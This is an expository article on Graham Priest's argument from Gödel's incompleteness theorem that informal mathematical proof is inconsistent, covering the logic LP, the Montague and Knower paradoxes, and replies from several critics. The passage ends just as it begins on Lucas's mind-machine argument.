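# Graham Priest's argument from Gödel's theorem that naive proof is inconsistent

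## Gödel's theorem, naive proof and the idea of a true contradiction

Graham Priest argues in *In Contradiction* (2006) that the informal proofs mathematicians use to establish truths are inconsistent. His argument rests on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. By this theorem, any formal theory that contains enough arithmetic has a sentence that it cannot prove if it is consistent. Anyone who accepts the theory's axioms and rules can still show by informal reasoning that the sentence is true. Priest holds that informal mathematical proof itself meets the conditions of the theorem. If so, there is a sentence that mathematicians' informal methods cannot prove if they are consistent, but that they do prove. Priest infers that the methods are inconsistent and, because a proof establishes its conclusion as true, that some contradictions are true.

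Priest first put the argument forward in *The logic of paradox* (1979), as part of a case for treating sentences such as "This sentence is false" as both true and false. In *Priest, the Liar, and Gödel* (1984), Charles Chihara questioned whether informal mathematics is sound and whether anyone could formalise it. Priest replied the same year, and part of his reply went into the third chapter of *In Contradiction* (1987). The expanded 2006 edition keeps that chapter and adds another on inconsistent arithmetic, where Priest restates the argument and replies to Stewart Shapiro. Carrara and Martino (2020), in *A Note on Gödel, Priest and Naïve Proof*, count Shapiro and Francesco Berto among the critics who followed Chihara, and add objections of their own.

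### Formal theories and the coding of proofs

A formal theory is much stricter than the mathematics in a journal or a lecture. It consists of a language with an exact grammar, axioms, and rules for drawing conclusions from them. A proof in the theory is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and the theory proves the last sentence. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms govern zero, the successor operation ("the next number"), addition, multiplication and mathematical induction.

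Anyone who knows the axioms and rules of PA can check a purported proof line by line, without insight. Logicians call the proof relation of PA recursive because a mechanical procedure that always halts can decide whether a given sequence is a proof of a given sentence. The theorems are recursively enumerable, since a machine can go through all the sequences in turn and list what they prove. But if a sentence has no proof, the machine may go on searching forever.

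Gödel turned statements about sentences and proofs into statements about numbers. In the scheme that the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* takes from Gödel, each symbol has a number, such as 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". The string "0 = 0" gives the sequence 1, 5, 1, and these numbers become the exponents of the first three primes, giving 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone who knows the scheme can recover the string from 2430. A proof is a sequence of sentences, and its code comes from their codes in the same way.

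A theory represents a recursive function if it can prove the function's value for each particular input. Suppose that a theory T represents all recursive functions and that its own proof relation is recursive. Then its language contains a formula Prf(x, y) such that T proves Prf(m, n) whenever m is the code of a proof of the sentence with code n, and proves ¬Prf(m, n) otherwise ("¬" means "not"). If ⟨α⟩ is the numeral for the code of a sentence α, then ∃x Prf(x, ⟨α⟩), "some number x is the code of a proof of α", is a sentence of ordinary arithmetic that is true if and only if T proves α.

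### The diagonal lemma

What Gödel needed next was a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. English can produce one without the word "this", by a trick with quotation marks that *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses to prepare the reader for the arithmetic. A variant of it runs:

> "yields an unprovable sentence when attached to its own quotation" yields an unprovable sentence when attached to its own quotation.

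The sentence is about the result of attaching a certain phrase to its own quotation, and the result is that very sentence.

In arithmetic, we refer to a formula by its code, as we refer to a sentence in English by putting it in quotation marks. Take a formula α(v) with one free variable v. Its diagonalisation is the sentence that results from replacing v with the numeral for the formula's own code. This operation is mechanical, so T has a term d for it. If n is a formula's code and m is the code of that formula's diagonalisation, T proves d(n) = m. Priest's proof of the diagonal lemma then takes four steps.

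1. Start from any formula α(v), form α(d(v)), and let n be the code of this new formula.
2. The diagonalisation of α(d(v)) is α(d(n)). Call this sentence δ and let k be its code.
3. T proves d(n) = k, because k is the code of the diagonalisation of the formula with code n.
4. By substituting equals for equals, T proves α(d(n)) ↔ α(k), which is the same as δ ↔ α(⟨δ⟩).

So for any property that a formula α expresses, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The language of PA has no term like d, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* uses a longer formula for substitution instead to reach the same result.

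### The theorem in Priest's form

Priest states the theorem in a form that suits the use he makes of it. Let T be a theory that represents all recursive functions and has a recursive proof relation. Then there is a sentence φ such that:

- if T is consistent, that is, if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, T does not prove φ;
- if the axioms and rules of T are intuitively correct, an intuitively correct argument establishes that φ is true.

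More usual versions of the theorem leave out intuitive correctness and add that T does not prove ¬φ either, so T does not decide φ. Priest omits this addition because he does not need it.

The sentence φ comes from the diagonal lemma, with "has no proof in T" as the property. T therefore proves

φ ↔ ¬∃x Prf(x, ⟨φ⟩).

Suppose that T proves φ. By the equivalence, T also proves ¬∃x Prf(x, ⟨φ⟩). But the proof of φ has a code m, so T proves Prf(m, ⟨φ⟩), and therefore ∃x Prf(x, ⟨φ⟩). T then proves both a sentence and its negation. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove φ. According to Priest, the theorem needs little more than modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B), the step from an instance to "there is", and the substitution of equals, so it does not depend on the full strength of classical logic.

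To show that φ is true, Priest assumes that T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true. Either T proves φ or it does not. If it does, φ is a theorem and therefore true. If it does not, no number is the code of a proof of φ, and T proves ¬Prf(m, ⟨φ⟩) for each number m. Since T is sound, all these sentences are true, so it is true that no number is the code of a proof of φ. The equivalence is itself a theorem and therefore true, so φ is true in this case too.

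The remaining step is to show that T is sound, which relies on the correctness of its axioms and rules. The argument is by induction on the length of proofs. If α is an axiom, a person who accepts α can infer that α is true. If α follows from earlier sentences by a rule, the induction hypothesis is that those sentences are true. For modus ponens, they are α₁ and "if α₁ then α". The truth of the conditional implies that if α₁ is true, so is α, and since α₁ is true, another use of modus ponens shows that α is true. The other rules are handled the same way, with each rule used in the proof that it preserves truth. All theorems of T are therefore true. Logicians use the same kind of induction to show that the theorems of PA hold in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers with successor, addition and multiplication.

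This induction uses slightly more than T. It uses the notion of truth, and Priest allows that it may also need T's axiom schemes in second-order form, so that they cover all properties of numbers, not only those that a formula of T expresses. He thinks this is unproblematic, since whatever intuition supports the scheme would seem to support the stronger version. This is hard to dispute for PA, because few people accept induction only for properties they can express in the language of PA.

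The argument that φ is true does not assume that T is consistent. Many readers would not notice this, because soundness normally implies consistency; *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* treats it as obvious that a theory with true axioms is consistent. But inferring consistency from soundness assumes that a sentence and its negation are never both true, and Priest cannot assume this because he is arguing that sometimes they are. Carrara and Martino dispute his conclusion but agree with him on this point, and they offer a shorter proof. If a sound theory proves φ, then φ is true, and so the theory does not prove it. Therefore, whether or not the theory proves φ, φ is unprovable, and hence true. They observe that a believer in true contradictions can accept this reasoning, because it relies only on soundness.

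### Naive proof

"Provable" has so far meant "provable in T". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorems concern only this formal notion, which is always relative to a system, and a statement that a system cannot prove may still have a proof in the sense of a conclusive argument that it is true. Priest's argument is about proof in this second sense.

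Priest uses proof, as mathematicians understand it, to mean the deductive reasoning by which they establish mathematical claims as true. Mathematicians prove some of their premises from others, but this cannot go on forever, so they eventually reach premises they know to be true without looking for a proof. Priest calls these basic statements, and he calls the informal deductive arguments that start from them naive proofs. His examples of basic statements in arithmetic are that every number has a successor and the elementary facts about addition. A logician can derive such statements in a foundational system like Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, but nobody learns that every number has a successor from such a derivation, so it is not a proof in Priest's sense. Non-deductive evidence, such as a conjecture's success in every case anyone has tried, is not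 a proof in his sense either.

Priest leaves open which statements are basic and how mathematicians know them. He accepts that standards of proof change, and focuses on current ones so that his subject is definite. Mathematicians sometimes dispute particular axioms or methods, but he is more impressed by how far they agree, at any one time, on what counts as a proof. He suggests that without such agreement there would be no notion of proof at all.

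On this definition, a naive proof establishes that its conclusion is true, not just that it follows by accepted rules. This lets Priest move quickly from inconsistency to true contradictions. If φ and ¬φ both have naive proofs, both are true, whereas a formal theory that proves both may simply have a false axiom.

### Contradictions without explosion

In classical logic an inconsistent theory is useless because of the rule of explosion, by which any sentence B follows from a sentence A and its negation ¬A. Rodrigues (2025), in *What Is This Thing Called Dialetheism?*, traces the rule to the classical account of validity, on which an inference is valid if there is no circumstance in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Classically, A and ¬A are never both true, so the inference from them to B is valid whatever B is. If naive proof were inconsistent and obeyed explosion,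 it would be trivial, meaning that mathematicians could prove every sentence of their language, including 0 = 1.

Priest therefore needs a paraconsistent logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines as any logic without explosion. He also needs dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. A dialetheia is a true sentence whose negation is also true. *Dialetheism* (1998), in the same encyclopedia, recounts that Priest and Richard Routley coined the word "dialetheism" in 1981 with Wittgenstein in mind, who had likened Russell's paradox to a Janus head, facing both ways. Dialetheists usually think that only rather special sentences are dialetheias, and they do not hold that all contradictions are true.

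Many paraconsistent logicians reject dialetheism. Some of them want a logic for scientific theories that are inconsistent but still informative. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, for example, electrons orbit the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that orbiting electrons must radiate. Physicists did not infer from this contradiction that every claim about electrons is true. Others want a logic for databases with conflicting entries. Rodrigues and Walter Carnielli have developed paraconsistent logics that treat contradictions as conflicts in the available evidence, not as truths. Using a logic without explosion therefore doesn't commit one to Priest's conclusion, though his conclusion would be untenable without such a logic.

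In 1979 Priest proposed LP, the Logic of Paradox. Florencio Asenjo had published a similar idea in 1966. In LP a sentence may be true only (t), false only (f), or both (b). The clauses for the connectives are the familiar ones. Negation exchanges truth and falsity. A conjunction A ∧ B is true if both parts are true and false if at least one is false. A disjunction A ∨ B is true if at least one part is true and false if both are false. The only novelty is that a sentence may meet the conditions for truth and falsity at once.

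| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t |
| t | f | f | f | t |
| b | t | b | b | t |
| b | b | b | b | b |
| b | f | b | f | b |
| f | t | t | f | t |
| f | b | t | f | b |
| f | f | t | f | f |

An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion has the value t or b whenever all its premises do. Let A be "This sentence is false", with the value b, and let B be "0 = 1", with the value f. Then ¬A also has the value b. A and ¬A are both at least true but B is not, so explosion fails.

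Classical logicians often define "if A then B" as ¬A ∨ B. Under the same assignment, this conditional has the value b, so it and A are both true, but B is not. The conditional therefore violates modus ponens, a rule that mathematicians can hardly do without. Priest concludes that ¬A ∨ B is not what "if" means, and adds a separate conditional that obeys the rule.

Otherwise LP stays close to classical logic. If no sentence takes the value b, the two logics coincide, and even when some sentences do, they have the same logical truths. One of these is excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, which justifies the division into cases in the proof that φ is true. Another is ¬(A ∧ ¬A), the usual formula for the law of non-contradiction, which is true in LP for every sentence A but also false if A is a dialetheia.

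## How Priest derives the contradiction

In 1987 Priest derived the contradiction by applying Gödel's theorem to a formal version of naive proof. The 2006 edition adds a second derivation, from two principles about naive provability. This derivation assumes less and makes it easier to see what a defender of consistency has to reject.

### The 1987 argument

Suppose that a logician could write out naive proof as a formal theory T that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem. Critics dispute this, but if it is so, the argument runs:

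1. Assume that T is consistent. By the theorem, T does not prove its Gödel sentence φ.
2. The axioms and rules of T are those of naive proof, which mathematicians accept as correct. By the other half of the theorem, an intuitively correct argument establishes that φ is true.
3. That argument is itself a naive proof, and T formalises naive proof, so T proves φ.
4. This contradicts step 1. Hence T is inconsistent, and for some sentence α it proves both α and ¬α.
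5. A naive proof establishes its conclusion as true, so α and ¬α are both true.

One could question whether a dialetheist may reject an assumption because it leads to a contradiction, as step 4 does. Priest has two answers. First, anyone who keeps the assumption must accept that T both proves and does not prove φ, and so accepts a true contradiction. Second, the argument does not need the assumption, because the proof of Gödel's theorem shows directly that T is inconsistent if it proves φ, and steps 2 and 3 show that it does prove φ.

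Priest calls the argument non-constructive because it does not identify α, but φ can serve as α. Once T proves φ, it also proves that φ has a proof, which is equivalent to ¬φ. He gives an informal version with the sentence "This sentence is not provably true". If the sentence is false, it is provably true, and so true. It is therefore true. But we have now proved that it is true, so it is both provably true and not provably true.

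### The derivation from two principles

For the 2006 version, let β_N(x) mean that x is the code of a naively provable sentence, and let A ⊃ B abbreviate ¬A ∨ B. Priest assumes two principles:

- **Reflection:** for every sentence α, there is a naive proof of β_N⟨α⟩ ⊃ α.
- **Necessitation:** if there is a naive proof of α, there is a naive proof of β_N⟨α⟩.

By diagonalisation there is a sentence γ_N that is the same as ¬β_N⟨γ_N⟩. The derivation is short:

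1. β_N⟨γ_N⟩ ⊃ γ_N, by reflection.
2. β_N⟨γ_N⟩ ⊃ ¬β_N⟨γ_N⟩, because γ_N is ¬β_N⟨γ_N⟩.
3. ¬β_N⟨γ_N⟩ ∨ ¬β_N⟨γ_N⟩, by the definition of ⊃.
4. ¬β_N⟨γ_N⟩, since A ∨ A entails A.
5. γ_N, which is the same sentence as line 4.
6. β_N⟨γ_N⟩, by necessitation from line 5.
7. ¬γ_N, which is line 6 with a double negation in front.

All these steps are valid in LP, and none uses modus ponens for ⊃, which LP lacks. The move between γ_N and ¬β_N⟨γ_N⟩ requires only substitution of equals, because in Priest's version of the diagonal lemma γ_N is ¬β_N(t) for a term t, and t = ⟨γ_N⟩ is a theorem. Many other versions of the lemma give only a material equivalence, which would not be enough, since in LP one cannot infer one side of a material equivalence from the other.

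Beall (1999), in *From Full Blooded Platonism to Really Full Blooded Platonism*, argues that a logic can drop contraction, the rule that takes A → (A → B) to A → B, and keep reductio, the form of reasoning that leads from line 2 to line 4, as LP does. Many paraconsistent logics reject contraction, which might seem to rule out reductio as well.

### Visser's correction

The predicate β_N is a new primitive outside the vocabulary of arithmetic, so γ_N is not a sentence of arithmetic. To find a contradiction in arithmetic itself, Priest needs a predicate β built from zero, successor, addition and multiplication. If naive proof has axioms and rules that a machine could check, there is such a formula, with the same form as the provability formula of any other formal theory. Its Gödel sentence γ is ¬β⟨γ⟩.

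When Priest published the argument in a 2003 article, he did not distinguish β from β_N. The logician Albert Visser pointed out that the two are only extensionally equivalent, meaning they are true of the same numbers. This equivalence can hold without anyone having proved it, so a naive proof of a sentence containing β_N need not yield a naive proof of the corresponding sentence containing β. Priest accepted the correction and now gives the two derivations separately.

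Reflection for β no longer follows from the meaning of "proof", because β only describes a particular list of axioms and rules. Priest instead obtains it by proving by induction that these axioms and rules are sound. He then derives γ from reflection as before. The proof of γ shows that β⟨γ⟩ is true, which gives ¬γ.

The argument therefore assumes both that naive proof is axiomatic and that someone can recognise that the axioms and rules behind β are sound. Carrara and Martino make the second condition precise. Even if some formula is true of exactly the naive theorems, a mathematician might be able to see that each theorem is true without being able to establish that all of them are. γ could then be true and have no proof of any kind, and no contradiction would follow. The mathematician does not, however, have to know that β covers all naive proofs. If it does, then once γ has a naive proof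 the system also proves γ, and a search through its theorems will eventually confirm this.

### The classical diagnosis

A classical logician will recognise the derivation with β_N from Richard Montague's 1963 proof that no consistent theory containing a little arithmetic has a predicate that obeys both principles. Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, states the theorem for Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, and the predicate could stand for necessity or for being knowable a priori. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, derive the contradiction in English from the sentence "(D) is not demonstrable", where (D) labels that very sentence. They regard truth as only one of many notions that lead to this kind of paradox.

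Priest compares his paradox to the Knower, which David Kaplan and Montague published in 1960. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023) go through the original derivation in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack’s Criteria*. Let K⟨α⟩ mean that a certain person knows α, and let D be a sentence equivalent to K⟨¬D⟩. What a person knows is true, so K⟨¬D⟩ implies ¬D. D therefore implies ¬D, so ¬D follows. Suppose the person knows that K⟨¬D⟩ implies ¬D, and also knows the consequence we just derived from it, ¬D. Then K⟨¬D⟩ is true, so D is true as well. Kaplan and Montague assume only that this person knows one instance of reflection and one of its consequences, not that people know everything provable. A modest restriction of necessitation may therefore not avoid the paradox. De Vos and colleagues find little consensus on a solution, although the principle that knowledge implies truth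 is widely accepted.

Provability in PA produces no paradox, because PA satisfies only one of the principles. Here Pr⟨α⟩ abbreviates ∃x Prf(x, ⟨α⟩), where Prf is the proof relation of PA. Necessitation holds because if PA proves α, and n is the code of the proof, then PA also proves Prf(n, ⟨α⟩) and hence Pr⟨α⟩. Reflection fails for the Gödel sentence φ of PA. If PA proved Pr⟨φ⟩ ⊃ φ, then φ could be proved in PA as in lines 1 to 5 above, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

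By Löb's theorem, which generalises this, PA proves Pr⟨α⟩ ⊃ α only if it proves α. To see why, suppose PA proves Pr⟨α⟩ ⊃ α, and take a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to Pr⟨ψ⟩ ⊃ α.

1. PA proves that if ψ is provable, so is Pr⟨ψ⟩ ⊃ α, because the two are provably equivalent.
2. PA also proves that if ψ is provable, so is Pr⟨ψ⟩.
3. Hence PA proves Pr⟨ψ⟩ ⊃ Pr⟨α⟩ and, by the supposition, Pr⟨ψ⟩ ⊃ α.
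4. This last sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. By necessitation it proves Pr⟨ψ⟩, and by step 3 it proves α.

Priest finds it odd that truths as innocent as the instances of reflection are unprovable. The classical explanation is that mathematicians believe them because they trust PA, on grounds that go beyond PA. They can add the instances as axioms, but the resulting stronger theory has its own provability predicate, to which Löb's theorem also applies.

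### What a defender of consistency has to give up

This explanation does not easily apply to naive proof, because any deductive argument that establishes a mathematical truth is already a naive proof. A defender of consistency has to reject either one of Priest's principles or the predicate β_N.

A defender who rejects reflection can still hold, as with PA, that every instance of it is true, and deny only that all the instances have naive proofs. The defender therefore need not say that some naively provable sentence is false. Priest replies that reflection is analytic, since it follows from what naive proof is, and that what is analytic in this way is naively provable. This is awkward for the defender, because we seem to know, from thinking about what a proof is, that proofs establish truths. The defender would have to say that such thinking gives us knowledge but not proof.

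Priest defends necessitation by arguing that the fact that someone has naively proved α is itself a proof that α is provable. Dean (2014) rejects the unrestricted rule in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*. He analyses it in a logic whose formulas can state that a particular proof proves α, as well as that some proof of α exists. This logic lets him split the rule into several principles for reasoning about proofs, and he argues that one of them is intuitively invalid.

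A third option is to replace the predicate with an operator, "it is provable that", which attaches directly to sentences, as "not" does. Diagonalisation then cannot be applied, because it works on predicates of codes. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, reports this as the usual lesson drawn from the Knower but argues that switching to operators is not enough to escape the paradox. Halbach and Rossi also note that operators alone cannot express general claims. "Some true sentences have no proof" would be one such claim.

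De Vos and colleagues judge solutions by Susan Haack's criteria, one of which is that there must be objections to the rejected principle besides its leading to paradox. This matters because Priest regards any direct appeal to consistency as question-begging. Dean's argument meets this requirement, but merely pointing out that Montague's theorem rules out the combination does not, since a theory with a paraconsistent logic can keep both principles and accept the contradiction.

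### Is the contradiction part of mathematics?

Even if both principles hold, there is still the question of whether the contradiction belongs to mathematics. Beall thinks it does. He argues that Mark Balaguer's "full blooded platonism", on which every consistent mathematical theory truly describes some part of the mathematical realm, should include inconsistent theories too. He derives the contradiction from a sentence equivalent to its own informal unprovability, and sees "little hope of denying" that this sentence belongs to informal mathematics. Mathematicians could remove the contradiction by formalising their subject, but the formalised mathematics would be incomplete.

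Tanswell, in *Saving Proof from Paradox*, denies this. He distinguishes statements about mathematics from statements that are part of it. "Mathematics is traditionally done on blackboards" is about mathematics but not part of it. The claim that a square building with sides of 12 metres covers 144 square metres is part of mathematics but not about it. He argues that informal provability is a notion we use to talk about mathematics. It has no precise mathematical definition, and it is not connected to notions like group, integer and derivative the way those are connected to one another. The paradox may still show that a natural-language concept is inconsistent, but that would support dialetheism no more than the liar paradox already does.

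The lack of a precise definition is weak evidence by itself. "Effectively computable" had no precise definition before the 1930s, but mathematicians already had problems that depended on it. Tanswell could answer that the notion became mathematical only once it was defined, and that informal provability still lacks a precise definition.

Carrara and Martino reach a similar result without having to settle what counts as mathematics. If β_N is a predicate for the provability of arithmetical sentences only, then the two principles apply only to those sentences. Since γ_N contains β_N, it is not an arithmetical sentence, and the derivation cannot continue beyond line 1. If β_N instead covers every sentence of the extended language, including those that contain β_N, the paradox is genuine, but the inconsistent theory is arithmetic plus β_N and its principles. It does not follow on either reading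 that arithmetic is inconsistent, although Priest draws that conclusion from the derivation with β_N before he introduces β.

### What the argument adds to the liar

Priest concedes that the liar paradox gives no reason to think that the purely arithmetical part of a previously consistent arithmetic becomes inconsistent when a truth predicate is added. Any arithmetic based on LP can gain a predicate Tr with a rule that lets us infer Tr⟨α⟩ from α and α from Tr⟨α⟩. Let the liar sentence λ be ¬Tr⟨λ⟩. By excluded middle, either λ or ¬λ holds, and the rule lets us derive each from the other, so both hold. Yet the extension is conservative, meaning that it proves no new sentences in the old vocabulary, so the purely arithmetical part remains consistent if it was consistent before. But Priest finds it arbitrary to exclude truth from "pure arithmetic", because truth has as good a claim as identity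 to be a logical notion.

The same holds for β_N, because a predicate with the rule for Tr satisfies both of Priest's principles. Necessitation is one direction of the rule. Reflection holds because either ¬Tr⟨α⟩ holds, or Tr⟨α⟩ holds and α follows, so ¬Tr⟨α⟩ ∨ α holds either way. In LP, then, reflection and necessitation are compatible with a consistent arithmetic. The derivation uses weaker premises than the liar does. It does not require α and "α is provable" to be equivalent, and it allows the step from α to β_N⟨α⟩ only after someone has proved α. Anyone who answers the liar by denying that every truth satisfies the truth predicate therefore still needs an answer to the argument about proof.

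The 1987 argument is closer to the liar paradox than it looks. By step 3, T proves its own soundness, so it must have a truth predicate for its own sentences. Priest infers that T also proves the semantic paradoxes, and he calls Gödel's paradox a special case of them. If so, the liar is enough to show that T is inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem isn't needed. Carrara and Martino object that the proof of the Gödel sentence requires a truth predicate only for arithmetical sentences. That is correct for PA, but in T a proof of an arithmetical theorem may include sentences about truth, and an induction on the length of proofs has to show that these are true as well.

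The derivation with β would give Priest more than the liar does. Its contradiction concerns γ, which is a sentence of arithmetic even if it is also about something else, so neither Tanswell's distinction nor the point about the extended language would place the contradiction outside mathematics.

### Could naive proof simply be unsound?

A critic can accept steps 1 to 4 of the 1987 argument and reject step 5. Mathematicians have given up accepted methods before, and discovering an inconsistency would normally be a reason to do so again. Perhaps naive proof is inconsistent because some naive proofs have false conclusions.

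Priest replies that a general suspicion of accepted methods would count against every argument, so the critic must name a particular principle and give grounds for doubting it. Since Montague's work, reflection and necessitation have been the obvious candidates. Finding grounds to doubt either is harder, because the critic can't simply cite the contradiction.

Priest also doubts that the standards of a practice can be wrong as a whole. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that the rules of a practice may define what counts as correct. People can hold false theories about their own rules, but it is unclear what it would mean for the rules themselves to be wrong as a whole. Priest uses Imre Lakatos's study of the Descartes–Euler conjecture about polyhedra to answer apparent counterexamples from the history of mathematics. According to Lakatos, the critics who "refuted" the conjecture had stretched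 the word "polyhedron" to cover objects that its first provers never had in mind, so the theorem was still true in its original meaning. Priest admits that a realist, who thinks mathematical facts are independent of practice, might be able to make sense of such a mistake. He rejects realism, but a reader who accepts it has little reason to be persuaded by this reply.

Priest grants the critic's point in the reply he considers perhaps the most decisive. He supposes that naive proof is unsound and that mathematicians repair it, so that its formalisation is a sound theory T′. T′ will still represent all recursive functions, unless elementary arithmetic itself needed repair, and Priest argues that its proof relation will still be recursive. If T′ is consistent, the 1987 argument applies to it and leads to a contradiction. So T′ is inconsistent, and since it is sound, some contradictions are true.

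This works only if the argument that the Gödel sentence of T′ is true can be carried out within T′. A sound theory can lack such an argument. PA, for example, cannot prove its own soundness. Priest answers that proving the soundness of T′ takes hardly more than T′ in second-order form, and that it would be desperate to call T′ sound and its second-order form unsound. But the critic can accept that both are sound and insist that they are different theories, each with a Gödel sentence that it does not prove. The critic must then concede that T′ does not contain every correct method of proof, and must say the same of any other formal theory that mathematicians can recognise as sound.

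## Whether naive proof meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem

The derivation with β_N does not require naive proof to be a formal theory. In his lecture slides *Gödel's Theorem*, Priest (2016) repeats it for the set of all analytic truths in an arithmetical language with a provability predicate, without assuming that this set has axioms. The derivation with β, which yields a contradiction in pure arithmetic, works only if a machine could list the arithmetical sentences that have naive proofs.

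Naive proof can represent all recursive functions, as Priest's version of Gödel's theorem requires, because it includes ordinary arithmetic. Critics dispute whether a logician could formalize naive proof as a single theory and whether a machine could check its proofs.

### One mathematics and many formalisations

Priest admits that naive proof is not a formal theory as it stands, but thinks we can treat it as one "without injustice". He argues that a logician could tidy up the fragment of English that mathematicians use until it had an exact grammar, and that mathematicians themselves accept that they could formalise informal mathematics if there were a point in doing so. Chihara had questioned whether naive proof can be formalised in *Priest, the Liar, and Gödel*, and Priest replied in *Logic of paradox revisited* (1984).

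Tanswell thinks Priest argues too quickly here. Most mathematicians presumably also believe that mathematics is consistent, so Priest can't treat their opinion as decisive. Nor would tidying up the language lead to a single result, since even simple mathematics has several formal translations. In set theory, for example, one can define the number 2 as {{∅}} or as {∅, {∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and nothing in informal arithmetic favours either definition. A claim about "the" formalisation of mathematics is therefore about many formalisations, and Priest would have to explain which of them are adequate. Tanswell compares the task to what Rudolf Carnap called explication, in which one replaces a vague concept with a precise one and judges the replacement by its usefulness and simplicity, so that several replacements may do well.

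Tanswell also doubts that one system could cover the whole of mathematics. Algebra and geometry proceed so differently that each may need its own rules, and some informal proofs consist partly or wholly of diagrams. Mathematicians also work in different logics. A theory that covered all their work would include classical logic, so a single contradiction would make it trivial.

Priest could reply that a study of classical logic consists of statements about what follows in it, which one can formalise without adopting its rules. But most mathematicians also use classical logic in their own reasoning. They constantly use disjunctive syllogism, the inference from A ∨ B and ¬A to B, which fails in LP for the same reason as modus ponens for ⊃. Priest's formalisation must either omit this rule, and so leave out part of mathematical practice, or allow it only where A is not a dialetheia. In the second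 case, checking a proof mechanically would require determining which sentences are dialetheias, and there may be no mechanical way to do that.

If Tanswell is right that logicians can formalise mathematics only in fragments, the 1987 argument fails at step 3, where Priest infers that T proves φ because φ has a naive proof. A formal theory of one fragment need not contain that proof. For example, PA proves neither its own Gödel sentence nor Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of natural numbers eventually reach zero, even though they may first grow enormously. Mathematicians prove both by methods that go beyond PA, and usually conclude only that PA is incomplete.

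The force of this objection depends on what Priest needs a formalisation for. β has to be true of the right arithmetical sentences, but it does not have to reproduce their proofs. Carrara and Martino use this weaker sense of formalisation, in which a formula formalises naive provability if it is true of exactly the naively provable sentences of arithmetic and a machine could list these sentences. How one defines 2, or whether a proof used a diagram, then makes no difference as long as the same arithmetical sentences are provable.

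Fragments alone do not block the argument either. If there are finitely many, one machine can list the arithmetical theorems of all of them. If mathematicians can also prove each fragment sound, they can prove that everything on the list is true, and so give a naive proof of the list's Gödel sentence. To block the argument, Tanswell would need infinitely many fragments with no rule for generating them, or a fragment that nobody can prove sound.

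Tanswell's last objection is that Priest changes the subject, because he sets out to show that informal proof is inconsistent and then reasons about a formal theory. This charge is hard to sustain on Carrara and Martino's definition, since facts about which sentences have informal proofs are facts about informal proof. Shapiro's *Incompleteness and Inconsistency* avoids the problem differently, by reconstructing the argument without informal notions or Church's thesis, using a formal theory that has a truth predicate and proves its own Gödel sentence. But a contradiction in that theory is true only if the theory is sound, and to believe that it is sound, a reader would have to accept its axioms on informal grounds.

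### From recognising proofs to checking them mechanically

Priest argues that people must be able to recognise a proof as a proof, because its purpose is to settle whether something is true. He quotes the logician Alonzo Church, who argued that if there were no certain way to tell whether a sequence of formulas is a proof, the audience could fairly demand a further proof that it is one, and this further proof ought then to count as part of the whole. Priest next applies Church's thesis, which is that anything a mechanical procedure can decide is recursive in a precise mathematical sense. He concludes that the relation between a proof and what it proves is recursive.

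Carrara and Martino object that Church's thesis applies only to mechanical procedures. They agree that an ideal mathematician can tell whether any given argument is a proof, but they strongly doubt that this ability is mechanical. They quote a similar objection that Shapiro made in 2019, that an instruction to check whether something is a good proof is not a step in an algorithm, because an algorithm leaves no room for creativity or intuition. Priest cites Michael Dummett on the recognisability of proofs, but Dummett gives him little support on this point. Dummett describes intuitionists, who reject the idea of mathematical truths beyond the reach of proof, as certain about each particular proof but unable to delimit all possible proofs in advance.

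The objection is correct about Church's remark, which shows at most that people can recognise proofs, not how they do it. Priest answers the further question by appealing to how people learn. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so nobody can learn them from a list, yet people who have learned mathematics agree about new cases. He compares this with the way anyone can produce and recognise numerals they have never seen before, because they have learned a few symbols and the rules for combining them. Without such rules, he thinks, agreement about proofs would be inexplicable. In 2006 he adds that the human brain is presumably some kind of finite-state machine, which could not grasp the notion of proof if it had no axioms. In the 2016 slides he calls axioms "the most natural explanation" of how people learn to prove things.

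Carrara and Martino give another account of this learning, on which people acquire the notion of proof directly from the notions of truth and knowledge. They take a proof to be any argument that leads with absolute certainty to knowledge that a sentence is true. Such an argument may use the intuition that only finitely many numbers come before any given number. They say no formal system captures this intuition, because the axioms also have non-standard models, in which some "numbers" come after all the ordinary ones. But it does not follow that the intuition lets mathematicians prove more than a machine could list. Their account also does not explain how a person can tell that an unfamiliar argument yields knowledge.

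Priest's explanation has gaps too. A finite-state machine has a fixed amount of memory, so it could not check proofs of unlimited length even in PA. He must therefore mean an idealised mathematician with as much paper and time as necessary. If the brain works mechanically, a machine could reproduce all of this mathematician's verdicts, whether or not anyone could state the rules behind them. But it would also reproduce the mistakes, and a mistaken proof is not a naive proof, because naive proofs establish truths. To get from a mechanical brain to a recursive proof relation, Priest needs a mechanical way of separating correct proofs from mistakes.

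### Lucas's argument in reverse

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" to argue that the human mind is not a Turing machine, that is, a computer. Roughly, his argument is that for any consistent machine proposed as a model of the mind, a mathematician can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, although the machine cannot prove it.

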